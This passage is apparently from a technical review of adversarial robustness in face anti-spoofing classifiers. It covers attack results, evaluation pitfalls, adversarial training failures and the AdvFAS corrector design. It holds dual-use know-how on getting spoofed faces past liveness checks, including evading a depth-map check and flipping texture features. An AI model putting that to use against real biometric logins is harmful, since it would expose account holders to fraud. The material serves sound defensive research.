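In *Exposing Fine-Grained Adversarial Vulnerability of Face Anti-Spoofing Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which parts of a spoof classifier are weakest. They trained three CNNs (VGG-13, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) and one transformer, Swin, on CelebA-Spoof, a dataset of 625,537 pictures of 10,177 people. Swin divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to one another.

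Each network had a shared backbone and several outputs. One output gave the live-or-spoof decision, and others estimated a depth map, a reflection map, the lighting, the type of spoof and facial attributes. The team attacked one output at a time with a single gradient step and measured the accuracy of the live-or-spoof decision.

Semantic feature augmentation (SFA) strengthens the attack by computing the gradient after adding a learned map that exaggerates the features the classifier associates with live or spoof faces. The perturbation budget was 0.2, or 51 levels out of 255, a change a person would easily notice.

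| Accuracy of the live-or-spoof decision | VGG-13 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.2% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Attack on the live-or-spoof output | 28.8% | 9.5% | 27.4% | 9.6% |
| Attack on the depth map | 44.8% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 33.0% |
| Attack on the reflection map | 64.8% | 33.4% | 33.0% | 34.1% |
| Most effective attack computed on another backbone | 11.9% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 13.0% |

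In Yang and colleagues' transfer results (last row), perturbations computed on ResNet cut VGG's accuracy to 11.9%, and perturbations computed on Swin cut DenseNet's to 9.0%. Both accuracies are far lower than when the attack used the victim model's own gradients. These results undermine the paper's conclusion, drawn from the attacked accuracies, that VGG and DenseNet are more robust than the other two models.

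The budgets match here, so this is better evidence than the CDCN result. A white-box attacker could use another network's perturbation, so VGG's worst-case accuracy is at most 11.9%. Under the most effective attack on each backbone, all four have accuracies between 9.0% and 11.9%, and the apparent advantage disappears. VGG's and DenseNet's gradients may mislead a single-step attack, whether or not they would mislead one with more steps.

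The results for depth and reflection maps are harder to interpret. On ResNet-18 without SFA, attacking the depth map changed the live-or-spoof decision only 0.4% of the time, and attacking the reflection map changed it 0.01% of the time. With SFA, both figures rose to about 67%. But Yang and colleagues also list a success rate of 71.3% for SFA with no gradient step, so most of that 67% may be unrelated to depth or reflections.

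The 0.4% isn't evidence that depth maps are a defence either, because the decision in this design comes from a separate output, which spoiling the depth map needn't affect. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Depthnet, a network that learns from depth maps, was 91.1% accurate on unaltered WMCA images and 22.2% under PGD.

When Yang and colleagues attacked the live-or-spoof output instead, the depth maps produced by ResNet, DenseNet and Swin hardly changed. A designer might therefore reject any image that scores as live but has a flat depth map. This would probably catch an attacker who didn't know about the check, but one who did could raise the liveness score and shape the depth map at the same time.

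### Choosing an architecture as a defence

Tests give little reason to expect that replacing a CNN with a transformer would solve the problem. Swin did no better than ResNet-18 in the experiment above. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that white-box attacks on transformers succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on every dataset, compared with 79.6% to 99.5% for CNNs.

Large-scale pretraining hasn't prevented these failures in a related task, detecting AI-generated images. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports that performance collapsed on all five detectors it tested under PGD attacks at 8/255. Some of the detectors were built on CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. Spoof classifiers detect different traces, but they use similar backbones and face the same attack.

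Few studies have directly tested transformer-based liveness models. In a 2026 talk, Idris Zakariyya of the Alan Turing Institute compared a ResNet-50 with a pretrained vision transformer on CASIA-FASD, using 1,200 spoof images and 455 live ones. *Robustness of AI-Based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Identity Proofing* lists nine attacks for a full evaluation but reports on only two, the single gradient step at 8/255 and a "shadow attack" of 10 steps.

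Trained to concentrate on the hardest examples, the transformer separated live faces from shadow-attacked images with an AUC of 96.75%. AUC is the probability that a random live face scores higher than a random attack image, so it doesn't give the share of spoofs accepted at the threshold a bank would use. Zakariyya calls the work an initial step, and its results don't show how the transformer would perform against PGD or AutoAttack.

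An unusual architecture may still help against attackers who don't have the model. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, found that perturbations transfer mainly within families of similar architectures. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested 60 detectors built on six backbones. Perturbations computed with AutoAttack on one detector fooled another only 7.21% of the time on average, and sharing a backbone affected transfer the most.

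However, the average rose to 19.52% when Mamede and colleagues used a version of C&W that averages over random transformations. With this attack, shared pretraining and training data mattered more than a shared backbone. This is a problem for liveness detection, where many teams train on the same few public datasets. A defender also can't use a single attack to estimate the risk of transfer, even if it is a very strong white-box attack.

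Attackers are also improving their methods for liveness models. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* argues that an attack on the final liveness score fits the surrogate model too closely. Its attack instead pushes the network's intermediate features towards those of live faces.

Cai and Chen (2019), in *Learning deep forest with multi-scale Local Binary Pattern features for face anti-spoofing*, proposed a more radical change of architecture, replacing the CNN with a large collection of decision trees. The trees receive hand-designed texture features, called local binary patterns, instead of pixels. For each pixel, the software records which surrounding pixels are at least as bright, then counts how often each pattern occurs.

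The system made no errors on Replay-Attack at the threshold where its two error rates are equal. Cai and Chen argue that it would also be safer, because earlier studies found that adversarial examples don't transfer well between models that use different features. They suggest combining it with other kinds of model. They did not attack their own system.

The argument is reasonable for perturbations computed on a CNN, but it doesn't cover an attacker who targets the texture features. Suppose a pixel has brightness 120 and its eight neighbours all have brightness 121, so all eight bits of the pattern are 1. If the attacker raises the central pixel to 122, all eight bits become 0. Smooth skin contains many such areas, so changing pixels by at most two levels can alter many patterns.

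PGD would fail against this system because decision trees have no useful gradient, but a query attack doesn't need one. Architecture can make transfer attacks less reliable and particular attacks less convenient. None of these experiments shows an undefended architecture withstanding a well-designed white-box attack.

### What a valid test needs

A tester should report APCER and BPCER separately, because their average, ACER, can hide a complete failure. After 10 steps of PGD, SAFAS accepted every spoof, but its ACER was only 53.3%. CDCN's ACER after 1,000 queries was 34.2%, although it accepted nearly two thirds of the spoofs. A single success rate that combines spoofs accepted as live with live faces rejected as spoofs has the same problem.

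A valid test must use the same threshold for unaltered and attacked images, and that threshold must be fixed beforehand on development data. Xu and colleagues used the threshold with the lowest ACER. If they chose it on the test data, their results on unaltered images may look better than they should.

The attack also needs enough steps. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes the single gradient step as a lower bound on attack strength. A single-step test can show that a model is not robust, but a model that passes may still fail against another attack. The tester should keep adding steps until the success rate stops rising. Because one PGD run may get stuck where another would succeed, the tester should then restart from several random points within the budget and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

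If a stronger attack does less damage than a weaker one, the stronger attack may have been poorly run. In *CapsFake* (2025), a detector of AI-edited images called UnivConv2B caught 94.3% of unaltered fakes, 15.3% under the single-step attack and 51.0% under PGD. PGD can take the same single step and then improve on it, so it shouldn't do worse at the same budget. Either the settings weren't comparable or the PGD attack was badly tuned. This also casts doubt on the paper's main result, because the proposed detector's rate of 96.8% comes from the same PGD test.

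Raising the budget is another way to check the attack. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a well-run attack can't become less successful as the budget grows. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the spoof with any photo that the classifier already accepts, so an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time is faulty.

Without SFA, the single-step attack in Yang and colleagues' tests had a success rate of 65.8% at a budget of 0.06, 69.0% at 0.1 and 69.8% at 0.2. This flat curve probably reflects the attack's limits, since one long, straight step can overshoot the best point. Even PGD reached only 70.5% at 0.1, or about 25 levels, on their undefended ResNet-18. In the Amazon test, PGD got every spoof past a different ResNet-18 with a budget of 8 levels.

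AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, reduces the risk of a badly tuned attack. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and a query attack that needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. On WMCA, HRFP withstood 12.6% of PGD attacks but 3.0% of AutoAttack attacks, so a test with PGD alone would have made it look about four times as robust.

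One of AutoAttack's standard loss functions cannot be used on a live-or-spoof model, because it divides by the gap between the model's largest and third-largest outputs and such a model has at most two. The tester has to substitute another loss and report the change.

A test should include gradient-free attacks even when AutoAttack has already run one. If a query or transfer attack succeeds more often than PGD at the same budget, the gradients are probably misleading, and the tester should report the higher success rate. Query attacks can also miss weaknesses, as the SAFAS results show, so their failure alone is weak evidence of robustness.

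An attack on a defended model must be adaptive, meaning that it accounts for every part of the defence. Random components often make this difficult. *PDA* (2026), a defence for models that answer questions about images, relies on randomly rewording text. An ordinary PGD attack follows the gradient for one random version and may fail on the next, so the evaluation includes attacks aimed at the random parts, as well as PGD at four budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. For a classifier with a second output that checks the first, such as the one Chen and colleagues propose, the attack must fool both outputs with the same perturbation.

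## Adversarial training of a spoof classifier

In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked images. The training software attacks the current version of the network, gives the altered images their correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, then repeats this thousands of times. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which is about networks that recognise everyday objects, describes the method as one of the few defences that withstand strong attacks. The published results for spoof classifiers are far worse, some of them probably because of a fault in the training.

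Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights θ that keep this worst loss low on average across the training images. With ε = 0, the formula describes ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the software approximates it with PGD.

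### The training loop and its cost

1. Take a batch of labelled images, for example 100.
2. Add a small random change to each image, within the budget.
3. Take one PGD step on each image to raise the loss, staying within the budget.
4. Repeat step 3 until PGD has taken, say, ten steps.
5. Run the perturbed images through the network once more and update the weights to lower the loss.
6. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the weights have changed.

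Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much computation as a weight update. With ten PGD steps per update, each batch therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training, and a three-hour training run becomes one of about 33 hours. The finished classifier runs no slower than before.

Shafahi and colleagues compared training times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes. Seven-step adversarial training took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training took 780. The ratio is 6.9, compared with the 8 expected from counting gradient computations per update (seven for the attack and one for the weights).

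They also avoided most of the added training time. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so their "free" training updates both at once. It repeats each batch several times in a row and runs fewer epochs to compensate. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes. The network was 85.96% accurate on unaltered images and 46.33% under PGD, compared with 87.25% and 45.53% for seven-step training.

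Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to training on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step, which researchers had dismissed as too weak. Starting the step from the unaltered image gave 85.18% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under PGD. A random starting point within the budget raised these figures to 85.32% and 44.01%. The method needs two passes per batch, but it is sensitive to step size. A step of 10/255 raised accuracy under PGD to 46.06%, while a step of 16/255 reduced it to zero.

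Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist only the single-step attack used in training, and its accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal the problem. They recommend running PGD on a small batch during training and stopping when accuracy on that batch drops. *SORA* (2026) still treats the collapse as a limitation of single-step training.

For a spoof classifier, the time saved by single-step training may not justify the risk. Wong and colleagues also sped up seven-step PGD training with a better learning schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. It then took 17.5 minutes to reach 45% accuracy under PGD, compared with 6.3 minutes for the single-step version.

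### Changing what the network learns: TRADES and AWP

A network can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. Either it was already wrong about the unaltered image, or it was right but the image lay within reach of the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the total error under attack as the sum of these two errors. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each. In simplified form, it minimises

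L(θ, x, y) + (1/λ) · max D(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where D grows as the scores for the unaltered and perturbed images move apart. A smaller λ puts more weight on keeping the scores together.

Suppose a classifier gives a spoof a liveness score of 0.10 before an attack and 0.40 after it. Standard adversarial training pushes only the 0.40 towards 0. TRADES pushes the 0.10 towards 0 and pulls the two scores closer together. Its loss always includes the unaltered image, which matters for spoof classifiers.

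Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), introduced in 2020, perturbs the weights as well as the pixels. After computing the perturbed images, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the update at that point and then removes the shift. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, and networks with such weights tend to stay robust on images outside the training set. AWP adds roughly one more pass per batch.

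RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, lists these methods on CIFAR-10. The budget is 8/255, or very slightly less for TRADES.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% | 56.17% |
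| Free | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| Fast | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |

On the same network, TRADES and AWP gained 9 and 12 points of robust accuracy over PGD training and lost about 2 points of clean accuracy. TRADES needs careful testing, though, because *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a later finding that it can mask gradients under some settings.

Small networks benefit less from adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports AWP figures of 81.11% and 50.09% on the smaller PreActResNet-18. RobustBench also lists three models that one team trained with 100 million synthetic images each. Robust accuracy was 66.10% for the largest network, 63.38% for the middle one and 58.50% for the PreActResNet-18. Spoof classifiers often have to run on phones, which may rule out the larger networks that gave the best results.

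### Why accuracy on ordinary images may fall

Suppose a replayed photo differs from a live one only by faint stripes, which make each pixel at most 4/255 brighter or darker. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 needs at most half of that to remove the stripes. The altered spoof is then identical to the live photo, so any classifier must give both the same score and either accept both or reject both.

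No classifier that relies on this cue alone can be robust at 8/255. A larger network or more training data wouldn't help. Combining evidence from thousands of pixels helps against random noise, but not against an attacker who can remove the cue from every pixel at once.

If the training also perturbs live images, stronger cues become unreliable too. The attack can add the stripes to the live photo at half strength and weaken those in the spoof by half, so both images have the same stripes. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, this works for stripes of up to 16/255.

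Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore cues that an attacker can erase and to use stronger ones, such as a visible bezel or a large colour shift. If there are no stronger cues, the best strategy may be to give every image the same label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues construct an example by dividing a line into stripes of width ε and labelling them alternately positive and negative. The perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered points but fails on every attacked one, because the attacker can always move a point into a neighbouring stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time in both cases, and no classifier has a lower error under attack.

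Real spoofs carry a mixture of cues, so the argument doesn't predict how much accuracy a real classifier must lose. Khan's model still had an average error of only 7.7% on images of 64 × 64 pixels, where most fine texture is gone, so coarser cues do exist, though they can also be faint. The argument applies fully only to an attacker who alters the file after the last camera has captured it, since showing the altered image to a camera would add new stripes.

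### The adversarially trained baselines

Chen and colleagues adversarially trained several spoof classifiers to compare with AdvFAS. They used PGD training with and without AWP, at perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, and tested the classifiers on the WMCA dataset. Each table cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then on images attacked with PGD.

| Training | Depthnet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | CMFL |
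|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.10% / 22.15% | 87.58% / 5.59% | 89.90% / 20.33% | 86.57% / 2.11% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 22.29% / 100% | 27.40% / 90.23% | 20.99% / 99.94% | 79.27% / 100% |
| PGD with AWP, 8/255 | 24.00% / 98.20% | 79.27% / 97.26% | 30.06% / 100% | 24.89% / 99.81% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 25.43% / 99.87% | 22.25% / 100% | 25.07% / 94.69% | 21.83% / 99.89% |
| PGD with AWP, 16/255 | 34.94% / 78.68% | 29.31% / 95.84% | 22.14% / 100% | 23.50% / 100% |

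Most of the adversarially trained models were nearly perfect under attack but less accurate than chance on unaltered images. Chen and colleagues explain that the training pushes the decision boundary away from the unaltered images. They treat the result as an extreme case of the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

The composition of the test set suggests a different explanation. Hamblin, Nikhal and Riggan (2021), in *Understanding Cross Domain Presentation Attack Detection for Visible Face Recognition*, count 27,740 images in the test part of WMCA's "grandtest" split, which Chen and colleagues used. Of these, 5,750 (20.73%) are live and the other 79.27% are spoofs. *Learning One Class Representations for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) reports nearly the same proportion of live samples in the whole dataset, with 347 live videos out of 1,679.

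A model that accepts every unaltered image as live has a clean accuracy of 20.73%, and one that rejects every unaltered image has 79.27%. The table also lists 79.27% for CMFL, ResNet-18, and a ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues trained on patch attacks.

Including the patch experiments, the paper has 28 results for these four networks after adversarial training. Twelve of the clean accuracies are between 20.77% and 22.29%, twelve are between 23.50% and 34.94%, and the other four are 79.17% or 79.27%. None is below 20.73% or between 35% and 79%. This pattern is very hard to explain as ordinary loss of accuracy. It fits two kinds of failure, one in which the model accepts nearly every unaltered image and one in which it rejects everything.

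The diagnosis doesn't depend entirely on matching numbers. Clean accuracy on this test set is

0.2073 × (1 − BPCER) + 0.7927 × (1 − APCER).

ResNet-50 trained with PGD at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 20.99%. At that accuracy, it must have accepted between 73.5% (if it rejected every live face) and 99.7% (if it accepted every live face) of the ordinary spoofs, so an attacker could get in with a plain photo.

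This also means the accuracy of 99.94% under attack can't be the true robust accuracy. An attacker can leave a spoof unaltered under any budget, so this ResNet-50's robust accuracy on spoofs is at most its accuracy on unaltered spoofs, which is 26.5%. The PGD attack in the test made the spoofs easier to recognise. A tester can avoid this overestimate by counting the unaltered image as the attacker's first attempt.

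The paper also averages the two accuracies, which hides the second kind of failure. The CMFL model that apparently rejected everyone averages 89.64%, slightly below AdvFAS's 91.00% on the same network.

### How the training could teach "perturbed means spoof"

When training AdvFAS, Chen and colleagues perturb only the spoof images, because an attacker has no reason to alter a live face. They don't specify whether they trained their baselines the same way. If so, and if the perturbed spoofs replaced the unaltered ones, a baseline network could have learned a rule unrelated to liveness. What follows is an inference from their results, and they did not test it.

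PGD raises and lowers pixel values in a pattern that looks unlike camera noise. A network can learn to recognise that pattern and classify any image that contains it as a spoof.

| Image | In the training data? | Answer under this rule | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, unaltered | Yes | Live | Yes |
| Spoof, perturbed | Yes | Spoof | Yes |
| Spoof, unaltered | No | Live | No |
| Live, perturbed | No | Spoof | No |

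The rule makes no errors on the training data. On the WMCA test set, it gives 20.73% accuracy on unaltered images and 100% on attacked spoofs, very close to many of the models' results. A perfect inner attack would expose the rule by finding the unaltered spoof, which fools the network. But PGD with a random start and a fixed step size almost always leaves some perturbation, so the training may never include unaltered spoofs.

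The choice of threshold supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues set what they call the optimal threshold on validation data. If those data had included unaltered spoofs in their normal proportion, a threshold strict enough to reject everything would have raised the clean accuracy from about 21% to about 79%. Their threshold makes more sense if the validation set contained live faces and perturbed spoofs, because the rule separates those perfectly.

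A different explanation applies to the models that reject everything. When an attack is strong enough to erase the spoof cues, the network can't tell spoofs from live faces. About four fifths of the WMCA images are spoofs, so the network then makes the fewest errors by labelling every image a spoof.

Speech researchers avoided both failures when they perturbed genuine and fake recordings alike. *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV* (2020) describes adversarial training of two networks that detect synthetic speech. One network's accuracy on attacked recordings rose from 48.32% to 92.40%, while its accuracy on unaltered ones fell only from 99.97% to 99.75%. The other's accuracy rose from 37.06% to 98.60% on attacked recordings and stayed at 99.99% on unaltered ones.

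This is encouraging but doesn't confirm the inference about faces. The speech team trained on unaltered recordings first, and synthetic speech may contain stronger cues than a good print does. Their attack also took only ten PGD steps. A direct test on faces would be easy to run. It would involve training the same network twice, once with perturbations on spoofs only and once on both classes, and reporting APCER and BPCER for unaltered images. A TRADES baseline would help too, because its loss penalises a network that accepts unaltered spoofs.

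### Milder losses in the same paper

Two other spoof classifiers, FAS-wrapper and PatchNet, did not collapse in this way. Their results on WMCA follow, again with accuracy on unaltered images first.

| Training | FAS-wrapper | PatchNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.31% / 2.36% | 91.64% / 4.54% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 73.83% / 99.04% | 74.16% / 97.46% |
| PGD with AWP, 8/255 | 72.34% / 96.39% | 73.81% / 98.56% |
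| PGD, 16/255 | 52.51% / 96.18% | 53.68% / 98.39% |
| PGD with AWP, 16/255 | 51.38% / 98.36% | 58.39% / 98.78% |

Doubling the budget lowered clean accuracy by another 15 to 21 points. A loss of this kind follows from the erasable-cue argument, because a larger budget lets the attacker erase stronger cues.

Even 73.83% is less than the 79.27% that a model would get by rejecting everyone. The FAS-wrapper model may still be much more useful than that, but accuracy alone can't show whether it is. A model would score 73.83% if it accepted every live face and 33% of spoofs, or if it rejected every live face and accepted 6.9% of spoofs. The FAS-wrapper model therefore rejects at most 93.1% of unaltered spoofs, so its reported 99.04% under attack again overstates its robustness, and it may partly rely on recognising the perturbation.

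On CASIA-SURF 3DMask, adversarial training lowered Depthnet's clean accuracy from 99.59% to between 31.40% and 31.88% in three runs and to 68.45% in the fourth. All four models were more than 99% accurate under PGD. Since 31.4% and 68.45% add up to almost 100%, the live share is probably a little under a third, and the same two failures probably occurred. Chen and colleagues don't give the live share for this dataset, so the evidence is weaker than for WMCA.

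The reported AUC on 3DMask for eight adversarially trained models ranges from 68.0% to 80.6%. A network that follows the "perturbed means spoof" rule would rank every attacked spoof below every live face, for an AUC of 100% on attacked spoofs. It could not tell unaltered spoofs from live faces, so its AUC on those would be 50%. On an even mixture of attacked and unaltered spoofs, its AUC would be 75%, so the reported results would fit the rule well if the test used such a mixture.

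A similar pattern appeared when Chen and colleagues printed adversarial glasses, put them on a 3D mask and recorded videos. Patch training raised Depthnet's accuracy on these images from 20.37% to 89.34%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 85.96% to 8.70%.

### Comparison with face matching and object recognition

Kilany and Mahfouz call adversarial training the most popular defence in face matching. They note that it takes longer than ordinary training and that a network hardened against certain attacks is still vulnerable to others. A face matcher may lose less accuracy than a spoof classifier, because it can use the shape and spacing of facial features, which a change of 8/255 cannot erase.

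Some attacks on matchers aren't limited to small perturbations. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generate a new face that a matcher accepts as the target but people see as someone else. After a single query of 100 images, more than 93% of their attacks succeeded against Amazon's commercial face-comparison service. There is no particular reason to expect training on small perturbations to protect against such a face.

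The best data on how much adversarial training reduces accuracy come from object recognition. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with undefended networks of the same or similar design. At 8/255, clean accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. About half of these comparisons used a similar design rather than an exact match. With exact matches only, the losses were 7.9 and 14.0 points.

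FAS-wrapper and PatchNet each lost about 18 points with PGD training at the same budget. That is more than twice the average loss for CIFAR-10, although a spoof classifier has only two classes to separate. Faulty training and faint spoof cues may together explain the difference, but the published results don't show how much each contributes.

The best object classifiers do much better than average. RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Its clean accuracy is 1.1 points below that of the undefended network on the leaderboard, but that network is much smaller, and the best undefended CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench's leading model has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.67%.

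The top CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. A liveness team would need synthetic spoofs with realistic traces of printing and recapture, which are harder to produce than images of animals and vehicles. This might be possible, since AdvGen trained a network to imitate how printing and replaying change a face image.

Even a robust accuracy of 73.71% would leave a login exposed, because an attacker who has the model can test altered images in advance and submit only one that works.

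### Giving the two mistakes different costs

Cost-sensitive training weights the loss for each kind of mistake according to the harm that mistake does. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses medical diagnosis as an example, where mistaking a cancerous lesion for a harmless one is far worse than the opposite error. Face login has the same imbalance, since an accepted spoof may cost someone their savings, while a rejected customer has to try again.

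*Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (2021) adds such weights to adversarial training to protect one chosen class. They raise the penalty for mistaking the protected class for any other, or any other for it. This works with ten classes, but with only "live" and "spoof" it covers every possible mistake, so it favours neither class. A spoof classifier needs separate weights for accepting a spoof and for rejecting a live face.

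A one-sided loss for a spoof classifier could have three parts:

w₁ × (loss on unaltered live faces) + w₂ × (loss on unaltered spoofs) + w₃ × (worst loss on perturbed spoofs).

The training perturbs only spoofs, as a real attacker would, so the network doesn't lose accuracy by learning to resist attacks nobody would make. Both failures on WMCA correspond to bad weights. The network can accept ordinary spoofs without penalty if w₂ is zero, and it can reject every customer if w₁ is too small.

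A network trained with all three parts could still recognise spoofs partly by the texture of the perturbation. Perturbing live faces in the direction that raises their liveness score might prevent this. The faces remain easy to classify as live, but the texture now appears in both classes, so the network can no longer use it to identify spoofs. This would need testing with an adaptive attack.

Changing the threshold can also account for unequal costs without retraining. Suppose accepting a spoof costs 20 times as much as rejecting a customer, and the score p is a reliable probability that the face is live. Accepting has the lower expected cost when 20 × (1 − p) < p, which means when p is above 20/21, or about 0.952. A fair comparison therefore measures how many attacks the old classifier and the cost-sensitive one each stop at the same BPCER. Otherwise the new classifier may look more robust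 only because it is stricter.

### What a higher BPCER means for customers

If a defence raises BPCER from 1% to 5%, the classifier rejects 50,000 of every million genuine attempts instead of 10,000.

Retries reduce the number of people who can't log in at all, but they also give an attacker more chances. If a million customers each have three independent attempts, about 125 of them fail all three at a BPCER of 5%, and about one does at a BPCER of 1%. But someone with an old phone or a dim room will probably fail repeatedly for the same reason, so the true number at 5% lies somewhere between 125 and 50,000.

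Spoofs are rare in most services, so the trade-off is worse than a balanced test set suggests. If there are 1,000 spoof attempts for every million genuine ones, a defence that stops every spoof still rejects at least 40 extra genuine attempts for each spoof it stops. An operator could reduce these rejections by using the stricter classifier only for risky actions, such as large transfers. If those make up 2% of genuine attempts, the extra rejections fall from 40,000 to 800 per million.

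## AdvFAS, a second output that corrects the liveness score

Chen and colleagues designed AdvFAS to avoid the sharp drop in clean accuracy they saw in their adversarially trained baselines. The network keeps an ordinary spoof classifier, called the detector, and adds a second output, called the corrector, that learns to predict when the detector is wrong.

Both outputs use features from the same backbone, so the second one adds little computation. The detector gives a liveness score f, the corrector gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the final score is f × g. The following example uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.5.

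| Image | f | g | f × g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live face | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Live |
| Ordinary spoof | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | Spoof |
| Spoof perturbed to raise f | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Spoof |
| Spoof perturbed to raise f and g | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 | Live |

The design aims for the outcomes in the first three rows. The fourth row describes an adaptive attack, and the defence's value depends on how hard such an image is to find.

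Since g is never more than 1, the final score is never higher than f. The corrector can therefore change an acceptance to a rejection, but not the reverse. For a given detector and threshold, adding it can only lower APCER (spoofs accepted) and raise BPCER (live faces rejected).

### How the two outputs learn

For each spoof in a training batch, the software computes a perturbation that raises f. It then passes the live faces, the unaltered spoofs and the perturbed spoofs through the network and computes two losses. The detector's loss is the usual one for a spoof classifier. The corrector's loss compares f × g with a target that depends on whether the detector was right:

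- If the detector accepted a spoof, perturbed or not, the target is 0.
- If it rejected a live face, the target is 1.
- If it was right, the target is f itself.

The ideal g is the target divided by f. That is 0 for a wrongly accepted spoof and 1 whenever the detector is right.

A mask removes the perturbed spoofs from the detector's loss. Without the mask, the batch would contain too many spoofs, and the detector would get worse at ordinary images.

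The software also treats f as a constant in the corrector's loss whenever the detector is right. This loss compares f × g with f. When g is 1, the loss is 0.50 at f = 0.80 and 0.20 at f = 0.95, so training could otherwise reduce it just by making the detector more confident. When the detector is wrong, the gradient still reaches the detector, so it learns something from perturbed spoofs despite the mask.

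An ideal corrector outputs 1 for live faces and 0 for spoofs among the images the detector accepts. It is in effect a second spoof classifier, and most of the spoofs it must catch in training are perturbed. It could do well by learning the "perturbed means spoof" shortcut. The shortcut would do less damage here than in the baselines, because the detector still handles unaltered spoofs. This may be why AdvFAS keeps most of its clean accuracy, although Chen and colleagues did not test that explanation.

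The training perturbations target f and ignore g. The corrector therefore never practises on images that someone has altered to fool it.

### The source of the idea

The design comes from work on recognising everyday objects. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wanted a classifier that could withhold its prediction when it was likely to be wrong. They called this coupled rejection because it uses two related measures of certainty.

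Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to the class it picks, and true confidence is the probability it gives to the correct class. If the classifier is right, the two are equal. If it is wrong and its confidence is above one half, its true confidence must be below one half because the probabilities add up to 1, so anyone who knew both values could identify every such mistake.

Calculating true confidence requires knowing the correct answer, so Pang and colleagues estimate true confidence by multiplying confidence by a second output, A. They train the product to match true confidence. The ideal A is never above 1, because no class has a higher probability than the one the classifier picks.

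They also trained the underlying classifier adversarially, whereas the AdvFAS detector trains mainly on unaltered images. Their gains were small. On CIFAR-10, they set each rejection threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images. Under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255, the classifier was right on 58.21% of the images it accepted, compared with 57.30% for an adversarially trained classifier that rejected images based on confidence alone.

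Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), a different group, later tested the method with stronger adaptive attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. On CIFAR-10, its error was 51.2%, against 50.0% for ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold. They measured robustness on 1,000 images, so the difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign of an improvement. The method was also slightly worse than the simpler method on two datasets of digits.

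The same group reduced the error to 43.3% by rejecting any image whose predicted class changed after a short PGD attack with a very small perturbation budget. The check needs ten gradient steps per image, so it would make a liveness test considerably slower.

### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues adapt the main theorem of the earlier paper. Let 0 ≤ δ < 1. In their version, if f is above 1/(2 − δ) and g is within δ/2 of its ideal value for both a live face and a spoof, then the live face's final score is above one half and the spoof's is below it.

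With δ = 0.4, f has to be above 1/1.6, or 0.625. Suppose it is 0.9 for both images.

- For the live face, the ideal g is 1, so the actual g is at least 0.8 and the final score is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
- For the spoof, the ideal g is 0, so the actual g is at most 0.2 and the final score is at most 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

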